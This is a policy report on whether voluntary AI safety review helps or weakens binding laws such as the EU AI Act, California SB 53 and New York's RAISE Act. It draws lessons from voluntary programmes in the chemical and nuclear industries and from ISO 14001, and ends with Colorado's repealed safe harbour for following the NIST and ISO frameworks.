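# Does adding voluntary review weaken or strengthen binding AI safety obligations?

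## What binding AI safety duties exist, and what voluntary review adds

AI safety regulation consists of rules meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, such as unfairly rejecting job applicants or helping someone build a biological weapon. Legislatures wrote most of the binding rules after 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed laws on the most capable models in 2025. Over the same years, companies and governments developed voluntary arrangements such as published safety policies, outside testing, certificates and international pledges.

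People disagree about how the voluntary arrangements affect the law. Supporters think the arrangements reveal problems that regulators would miss and show lawmakers what to require. Critics think they reduce the pressure on lawmakers, let companies replace a strict duty with an easier one, or produce little except paperwork. Anyone proposing or judging a new layer of voluntary review needs to know what the law already requires.

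### Binding obligations and voluntary review layers

A binding obligation is a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce with a penalty or an order. A voluntary review layer is any check on an AI developer's safety that the developer may decline or leave without breaking the law. In September 2026 the White House and the major US developers agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. LaCasse (2026), in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines that followed as "binding" but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them. Despite that label, the commitment is voluntary until someone attaches a penalty.

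Voluntary layers come in five main kinds.

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the framework. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, wrote the early frameworks.

An ethics or safety board is a group of people from inside or outside the company who review its products or releases. The company's own rules set the board's powers, so some boards can delay a release while others can only advise.

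Outside auditors are organisations that a developer allows to test its model or check whether it followed its own framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI regimes, reports that New York legislators included an outside-evaluation duty in their first bill but removed it before signature, and that California legislators added one in July 2025 and later removed it. Developers in both states need only disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Illinois legislators kept the duty in their own bill, S.B. 315, so an audit that is voluntary in California would be mandatory under the Illinois text.

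A certified standard is a published specification that an accredited certifier checks a company against. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is the best known. Its certificate covers management processes, such as who is responsible for a risk and how staff record it, but does not assess whether a particular model is safe.

In voluntary government testing, a company agrees to let a public body examine its model before release. According to CSIS, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

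### The duties in law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, or in regulated products such as medical devices. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious dangers, secure the model and report serious incidents, and they may follow an official Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). The main duties for high-risk systems have not started because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on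 AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier developers, so the binding duties specific to them in the United States come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows the Californian model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets a start date of 1 January 2027.

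| Law | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and users of AI in listed uses and regulated products | Main duties start 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (products) | 3% of turnover or €15 million for most breaches, whichever is higher for large firms |
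| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine is €300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. Both states also reserve those penalties for large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must report and disclose but doesn't face the same fine.

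New York's version requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California's allows 15 days. New York also has some requirements that California lacks. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file that names its main owners, and it must pay a share of the regulator's running costs. A regulator with its own income and a register of the companies it oversees can more easily notice when a voluntary review has missed something.

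Both states' laws cover a narrow set of harms. A "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Neither state sets a level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model, so each developer chooses its own thresholds and is accountable for keeping to them.

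Voluntary review can bring in outside evaluators where the law only requires a company to disclose whether it used any, and it can give a government access to a model before release. It can also cover less severe harms than the law does, or start before a legal duty takes effect.

### The voluntary instruments

Some of the voluntary instruments are general tools. Any organisation may use the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and organisations can choose to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Other instruments apply to frontier models. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 20 companies by CSIS's count agreed to publish safety frameworks. A US executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government early access to their models. The September commitment added deadlines of 31 December 2026 for safety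 teams and outside evaluation partnerships, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and independent compliance committees.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a more detailed international text. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four research and civil society groups. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's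 *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

Developers who signed committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep a means of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to share warnings about serious incidents. Their commitment on outside evaluation is looser because they agreed to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that admits no outside evaluators can therefore argue that admitting them would not be appropriate in its case.

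The signatories of Macron's Paris Call set no deadlines and agreed no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed. Signatories do commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This largely repeats existing duties in countries that have such standards and has no effect in countries that don't.

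The Dumfries House Principles are looser still. King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes discussions on international affairs, then drew up ten principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. According to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), they state that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that caution at the frontier is common sense. Press reports call Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories, but the foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), says only that people from these companies contributed. It also says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Ditchley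 named no body to check companies against the principles. By the definition above, they are hardly a review layer, though a reviewer could use them as a standard.

### How voluntary review could help the law or hurt it

Complementarity is the claim that voluntary review makes a binding duty work better. Reviewers may find breaches that an understaffed authority would miss. Companies may also develop methods that legislators later adopt, and California offers some evidence of this. In SB 53, the legislature recorded that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was still not consistent or sufficient to protect the public. It then made the frameworks compulsory for large developers. A public promise can also help enforcement, because an authority that polices deception can compare what a company said with what it did.

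BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, which lets government and industry exchange information, from accountability, which also needs standards, independent evaluation and some way to judge conduct. The organisation runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in selling something more rigorous than review alone. The distinction is still useful because most of the instruments above provide information, but few lead to a judgement with consequences.

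Crowding out happens when voluntary review reduces demand for new binding rules or delays them. A legislator who sees companies testing their models may spend time on something else. American cigarette makers adopted their own advertising code in 1964, while the Federal Trade Commission was preparing compulsory health warnings. The next year, Congress barred the commission from requiring those warnings in advertisements until 1969.

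In regulatory substitution, the law lets a voluntary measure replace a duty or reduce the penalty for breaching it. One form is a safe harbour, which shields a company from some or all liability if it follows a named standard or passes a named review. Another is the EU's presumption of conformity, under which a product that meets an officially listed standard counts as meeting the matching legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. The substitute may be weaker than what it replaces. For example, the US workplace safety agency exempts sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections, so conditions at an approved site can worsen without an inspector visiting.

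California and New York in some cases let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. The state office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the designated text meets the state's reporting duty by doing so, and breaks state law if it fails to. Federal guidance that is otherwise nonbinding therefore becomes enforceable against a developer that opts in. The duties in both statutes apply in addition to those under other laws.

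Compliance theatre is review that produces documents and certificates without changing conduct. In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi obtained a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people.

These failures weaken the law in two ways. Companies may comply less with an existing law, for instance because an inspector trusts a certificate and stops looking, or the law itself may come later or require less. Each effect needs different evidence. The effect on compliance can be studied by comparing how companies behave under the same law with and without the review, but the effect on legislation depends on what lawmakers would otherwise have done, which nobody observes. Voluntary review can't reduce compliance with New York's law or the EU's high-risk duties until they take effect, so for now it can only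 weaken their content or delay them. Voluntary review may also help in one way and hurt in the other. Good audits could improve compliance with SB 53 while giving Congress an argument for federal preemption, in which a US federal law with lighter duties would override state laws.

The history of the state laws fits more than one explanation. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Legislators then wrote SB 53, and cut its maximum penalty from the $10 million recorded in a California State Assembly committee analysis to the present $1 million. New York similarly cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026). CSIS concludes that the heavier proposals failed and that modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. A supporter of voluntary review can argue that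 no law would have passed without the industry practice, while a critic can argue that the practice limited what the law requires. Company lobbying, which was intense against SB 1047, might explain the result even if voluntary frameworks played no part.

Anyone who has to judge a proposed layer can put these questions to its sponsors, in this order:

1. When other industries added a layer of this kind, did accidents or violations fall, and compared with what?
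2. Does any law give the layer an effect, such as a safe harbour, a presumption of conformity or a smaller fine?
3. Have AI companies kept similar promises better once a law stood behind them?
4. Is the layer likely to reduce the demand for a new law, or to delay one that is already on its way?
5. Where a government has tried voluntary review first, what happened next?
6. Can the reviewers stop or delay a release, or can they only advise?
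7. Would the reviewers report a fault, given who chooses and pays them, and who would receive the report?
8. What written terms would keep the binding duty whole if the review fails or the company walks away?

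## Start with the record of voluntary programmes in other regulated industries

Chemical makers, factory owners and nuclear utilities added voluntary review to their legal duties long before AI developers did, and researchers who measured what happened to pollution, accidents and legal compliance have reported conflicting findings. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write that some scholars consider voluntary pollution programmes quite effective, others useless, and others think they make matters worse. The disagreement comes partly from differences between the programmes and partly from the difficulty of finding a fair comparison.

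### Why joiners are hard to compare with everyone else

If factories with a safety certificate break the law less often than factories without one, the certificate may have improved them. But well-run factories may also be more likely to apply, and they would have had good records anyway. This problem, called self-selection, can also make a programme that does some good look useless, if badly run factories join to get help or avoid scrutiny. No study of these programmes avoids the problem entirely, because nobody assigned firms to join at random.

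Some researchers compare each firm with its own record before it joined, which removes any difference between firms that stays constant over time. Others use an instrumental variable, something that pushes a firm to join but has no other effect on its conduct. If firms that received the push behave better, the programme is the likely reason. This method fails if the push affects conduct in some other way, and statistical tests can only partly rule that out.

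### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people polled did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership.

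Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures and specialists a company should have, but not how much pollution it should cut. A company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing the codes, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks had much the same structure before any law required them.

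King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Members of the voluntary programme owned about a third of the plants. Federal law already required all of the plants to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the same data existed for members and non-members. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. They then measured how fast the scores improved.

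Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year at firm level, or roughly a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relied on limited data, because only firms that joined or left after 1990 could contribute to it. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that membership sped up improvement, and weaker reason to think that it slowed improvement.

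The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that stayed out, which would be a benefit. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could have produced the same pattern if the law weighed more heavily on non-members.

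Self-selection matters here because large, well-known and relatively dirty firms were the most likely to join. Dirty firms might find it hard to improve, or they might find it easy because they have not yet made the cheap fixes. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nobody can know in advance which way this biases the result. They also distrust the output figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because plants reported changes in output as a ratio and one whose production had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

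The published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Its main instrument was the characteristics of a firm's other plants. The draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes Responsible Care more attractive to the company, Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. This instrument doesn't work for firms with only one plant, so the paper used two others for the full sample: whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began, and how common membership was in its industry.

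Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of ordinary progress. This estimate would be wrong if a company's plants learned pollution control from one another, because conditions in New Jersey would then affect plants in Louisiana directly. The results also changed between versions of the paper. In the draft, which covered 2,735 plants, members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee relative to others, and in several models their air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9%. Both versions and the earlier study found that Responsible Care did not cut pollution, but how much harm it did is uncertain.

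Joining did reduce accidents, according to *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years and used pollution-related regulatory pressure as the instrument. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less notice. A voluntary code may help a company avoid harm it already wants to avoid. An AI developer, for example, has its own reasons to prevent theft of its models, but weaker reasons to reduce harm that falls on strangers and is hard to trace.

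From 2005 the association required every member to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at 1,460 chemical facilities. Both pollution studies therefore cover the earlier period, when members assessed their own compliance.

### ISO 14001 and compliance with the Clean Air Act

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001 in 1996, and by 2001 more than 36,000 facilities worldwide had registered. To earn the certificate, a facility must review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibilities, and set out how it will correct problems. Outside auditors check the system and return each year. Initial certification cost a facility from $25,000 to more than $100,000. The standard does not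 require a facility to show that its legal compliance or emissions have improved.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined 3,709 US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certification by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. They first estimated how likely each facility was to get certified, using past violations, inspections, size, emissions and local conditions. They then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, adjusting for those differences and for unmeasured ones that might affect both.

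Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year. Before statistical adjustment, the difference was only about four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which implies that, without certification, the facilities that joined would have done worse than the average facility.

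That adjustment partly relies on the assumption that emissions affect compliance only through a facility's decision to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this by noting that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures and seldom limit the quantity a plant may emit, and they report that adding emissions to the second step did not change their conclusions. The study is also weakened by its timing, because some facilities may have earned the certificate partway through the two years in which compliance was measured. Regulators also knew about the standard and thought well of it. One state official called it the "gold standard" for such systems, though he added that few regulators would pass a certified facility without scrutiny. If some inspectors did relax, the records would understate violations at certified plants.

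Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because of its audits. They conjecture that an auditor makes it harder for a company to take the certificate and do nothing, while the management system helps companies that break rules because they don't know them. A certificate alone guarantees neither effect. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on what their customers preferred, how closely those customers monitored them, and what sanctions they expected from them. Auditors can also go easy on the companies that pay them, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, showed.

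Potoski and Prakash state that they do not claim voluntary standards can replace mandatory rules, or that ISO 14001 would still work if those rules were weaker. One earlier study they review examined the EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked firms to cut emissions of particular toxic chemicals, and found that releases of those chemicals fell significantly after firms joined. Another found that electric utilities in a federal climate programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions no more than utilities outside it.

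### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant against performance criteria that the industry helped to write. The utilities pay for INPO and oversee it. According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, they also gave it "ample authority" to press individual members for change. They gave it this authority because they recognised that a failure at one utility would affect all of them.

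INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, while the NRC has a statutory duty to verify that every plant complies with federal rules. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one of the two cases it ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked an NRC inspection and a possible shutdown.

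Rees gives the fullest history of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* and credits it with surprising success in improving the safety and management of nuclear plants. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why Responsible Care did worse: INPO had fewer companies to deal with, regulation limited economic competition between them, and the NRC stood in the background as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

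This evidence is weaker than that from the chemical and clean air studies because it has no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that researchers struggle to isolate a programme's effect when almost all firms in an industry join at the same time. The NRC also strengthened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Plants became safer, but nobody can say how much safer they would have become under the NRC alone.

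Jack Devanney, a nuclear power advocate and a harsh critic of the NRC, rejects the claim that INPO's power came from the regulator. He credits the Price-Anderson Act, under which the owners of all US reactors share the cost of a large accident at any one of them. He argues that the utilities realised after Three Mile Island that they were insuring each other, and that a plant outside INPO would now find it almost impossible to get insurance. The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show which mattered more. Both depend on binding law, since Price-Anderson is a federal statute.

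INPO's success also raised the question of whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight, and Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, to find out. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) reports that the industry had set up INPO to make its operations safer, not to supplant the regulator. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017), an NRC working group suggested in 2017 cutting the staff hours for engineering inspections by 8 to 15%, while the industry proposed that the NRC drop those inspections and accept the plants' self-assessments. The Union is a long-standing critic of the industry, but the proposal shows how companies can ask to relax a binding duty long after a voluntary programme has succeeded. The NRC and INPO still work side by side, and INPO contributed a section to the NRC's *Tenth National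 Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

A company can promise to check its own conduct and then change nothing. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company can avoid much of the usual penalty if it finds its own violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and undertakes to prevent a repeat. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, investigated when facilities that commit to this kind of self-policing follow through and improve their compliance.

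Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators kept them under heavy surveillance, or when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

The finding about threats does not fit easily with the popular view that companies cheat unless someone frightens them, and that bigger threats should therefore produce more sincere promises. King and Lenox's results seem to support that view, because Responsible Care had no sanctions and did not reduce pollution. But if a regulator threatens a company only until it signs a promise, the company may have little interest in paying for the promised audits afterwards. Repeated inspections, by contrast, make breaking the promise risky in every later year.

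Short and Toffel explain the result through motives, arguing that the way regulators enforce the law can strengthen or undermine an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply. On this account, managers who volunteer tend to see the programme as their own, while those who sign under duress see it as something they must do to be left alone.

Another possible explanation is self-selection. An explicit threat brings in companies that would never have volunteered, and these may be less committed from the start. The threat would then lower the average commitment of the signatories without changing any company's motives. If so, a regulator can keep making threats but should expect less from companies that sign late. If threats instead damage motives, the regulator should avoid them even with willing companies. Under either explanation, a promise made to escape a penalty is poor evidence of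 future conduct.

The surveillance finding also has a selection problem. Regulators usually pay more attention to plants that worry them, which should make closely watched plants look worse. Short and Toffel found that these plants kept their promises better, so this bias probably hides part of the benefit of surveillance.

Their result on poor compliers seems hard to reconcile with the evidence on ISO 14001, where Potoski and Prakash found a smaller benefit (6.5 points) when they looked only at facilities with perfect records. But the facilities most likely to seek that certificate had middling records, and those that were always out of compliance seldom applied. Voluntary review may therefore help willing but disorganised companies most, and do little for the worst offenders, the ones legislatures usually have in mind.

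Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement. Schemes that reward a promise to self-regulate with fewer inspections, like the US workplace safety agency's programme for approved sites, remove the surveillance under which companies were most likely to keep the promise. But the study's data cover penalties under an existing law, not the prospect of a new one. The threat of legislation applies to a whole industry, and no single company can end it by signing a voluntary commitment.

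### What the successes share, and how frontier AI differs

| Programme | Measured result | Who checked members | What a failing member faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Pollution no lower (King and Lenox) or 15.9% higher (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger); fewer accidents | The members themselves | Offers of help; expulsion possible but unused |
| ISO 14001 | 7.7 points less time out of compliance after adjustment, about 1 point before (Potoski and Prakash) | Outside auditors, every year | A failed audit, with regulators still inspecting |
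| INPO | Large gains by Rees's account, with no comparison group | Teams of experienced operators | Pressure from peers, trouble getting insurance, action by the NRC |
| Commitments to self-policing | Promises kept better under heavy surveillance and without explicit threats (Short and Toffel) | The facility, and government inspectors | Ordinary legal penalties |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can see how a company performs and bring about consequences if it performs badly. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and have a forum for revising their rules. ISO 14001 and INPO broadly fit this description, and both supplemented binding law that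 regulators continued to enforce. The accident result for Responsible Care is the exception, and suggests that a company can improve without outside checks when failure would hurt the company itself.

The pollution studies are the best starting estimate for a new voluntary review that has no outside check and targets harm to other people, and they give no reason to expect improvement. With independent audits and an active regulator, it is reasonable to expect a modest gain in compliance. The evidence for a large gain comes mainly from one industry that had no comparison group.

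Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies. INPO has 27 members, and even fewer companies develop the most capable models. A small group can watch its members closely, and a disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of the others. But AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, whereas nuclear utilities had little reason to hide good practice from each other. Antitrust law may also stop AI developers from punishing a member that breaks a common code, a limit that King and Lenox identify for trade associations generally. And AI has no equivalent of Price-Anderson to make one developer pay for another's accident.

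AI also changes faster than reactor technology. A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so last year's inspection still roughly describes it, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times between annual audits. A certificate that covers management processes could remain valid when the model changes, but a judgement about a particular model could not, so reviewers would need to return with each major release and keep revising what they test for.

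AI also has nothing like the EPA's emissions reports, which let researchers compare chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that didn't. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Incident reports under the California and New York laws may eventually help, but they cover rare and severe events, and a year without a report could mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed.

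AI regulators also have less expertise than the NRC, which employs engineers who can inspect a plant, judge whether INPO's criticism is right and order a shutdown. The offices that enforce the state AI laws are new to the subject and depend largely on what developers publish and report. An AI developer that ignored its reviewers would currently face a much weaker regulator than a nuclear utility that ignored INPO.

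## Find the legal link: NIST and ISO frameworks alongside the law

ISO 14001 and INPO did not change their participants' legal duties. Legislators can also write a voluntary standard into law and give companies a legal advantage for following it. Whether that weakens companies' legal duties depends on how large the advantage is and what they must do to earn it.

American AI laws most often name NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

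### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

NIST released its framework in January 2023, with advice under four headings. "Govern" covers company policy and who is responsible for each risk. Under "map", a company works out what a system is for and whom it might harm. Under "measure", it tests for those harms and tracks them, and under "manage", it decides which to deal with first and acts on them. NIST does not certify anyone, so a company that claims to follow the framework is relying on its own assessment. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, which applies the same headings to systems that produce text or images. It covers 12 kinds of risk, including false statements and help with chemical or biological weapons.

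ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that an outside certifier can check. A company must adopt an AI policy, decide what level of risk it accepts, assess how its systems affect people, audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company may leave one out if it justifies the omission in writing.

Both frameworks concern how an organisation manages risk, and neither sets a safety level for a model. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants, and both find that it wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. One company tolerates a gap of 2 percentage points and the other a gap of 10. Each can write down its limit, make a manager responsible, test every quarter and satisfy either framework. A law that rewards companies for following these frameworks therefore rewards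 them for the procedure, whichever limit they chose.

### Five links, from weakest to strongest

A voluntary standard may have no legal effect, or it may help a court decide what "reasonable care" means, the care a sensible company in the same position would take. The law can also give a standard more weight by making it a safe harbour, attaching a presumption of conformity to it, or letting it replace the legal duty entirely.

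| Link | Who decides whether the company met the standard | What the regulator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The company, or a certifier it hires | Everything |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court, which weighs the standard with other facts | Investigate, sue, and argue that the standard was not enough |
| Safe harbour | The regulator when deciding whether to sue, then a court; the company usually has to prove its case | Investigate, and sue if the company misses a condition; a successful defence removes some or all of the penalty |
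| Presumption of conformity | Often the company itself, sometimes an outside assessor | Inspect, and penalise the company after showing that the product falls short |
| Full replacement | Whoever runs the substitute scheme | Nothing under the original duty |

California's SB 53 links standards to the law only weakly. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they take account of national and international standards, but following one gives them no legal protection.

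Replacing a legal duty entirely is less worrying when the substitute is another binding law. Colorado's 2024 AI act, for example, treated insurers as fully compliant if they were subject to the state's insurance rules on algorithms, and the insurance commissioner could still act against them. If a private certificate had replaced the duty, no public authority would have been able to do so.

The order in the table is a rough guide, because the conditions attached to a link matter as much as its type. A safe harbour that blocks all liability in return for a certificate protects a company more than a presumption that an inspector can overturn.

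### Colorado's defence, which never took effect

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. As the National Law Review explains, the NIST framework had two roles in the act.

One role of the frameworks was as evidence of compliance. A company using a high-risk system had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as the company's size, the type of system and the sensitivity of its data. Following NIST's framework therefore helped a company show that its programme was reasonable but did not prove it.

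The other role was in a safe harbour with demanding conditions. The company had to discover the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and cure it. It also had to comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The company had to prove that it met these conditions. The safe harbour applied only when the attorney general sued under the act, so it did not affect an applicant's discrimination claim under another law.

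A certificate alone would not have been enough. A company that found discrimination also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days, so the regulator would have learned of it even if the defence later blocked a penalty. This is one of the better ways to link a voluntary standard to a legal duty, though it gave companies little reason to search hard for violations that nobody else was likely to notice.

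Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect on 30 June. That act will now never apply (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so nobody can say how it would have worked.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mentions neither NIST nor ISO and contains no defence for companies that follow a standard. The legislature removed the duties that the standards had supported. Rice's (2026) *SB 189*, a comparison written for members of the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the duty of care, risk management policies, impact assessments and incident reporting among the deletions. Companies must still tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision, explain the system's role after an unfavourable decision, and let them correct data and ask for human review. The attorney general remains the only enforcer. Insurers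 under the state's algorithm rules still count as compliant in their insurance business.

Colorado removed its safe harbour for following a voluntary standard along with most of the duties the safe harbour covered, so it is not an example of a state strengthening its law by dropping such a standard. The new act is firmer on one point, since it states that complying with it does not excuse breaking any other law.

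Companies can also now avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within 60 days of receiving notice, if the attorney general thinks it is curable. Under the 2024 defence, a company had to find the fault itself and run a recognised programme, but now it can wait for the attorney general's notice. The attorney general may skip the 60 days for knowing or repeated violations, and the right to cure expires on 1 January 2030. From 2028 the attorney general must also report each year how many companies received a cure period and how many failed to use it. Those figures could show whether companies put off compliance until they receive notice. The act starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

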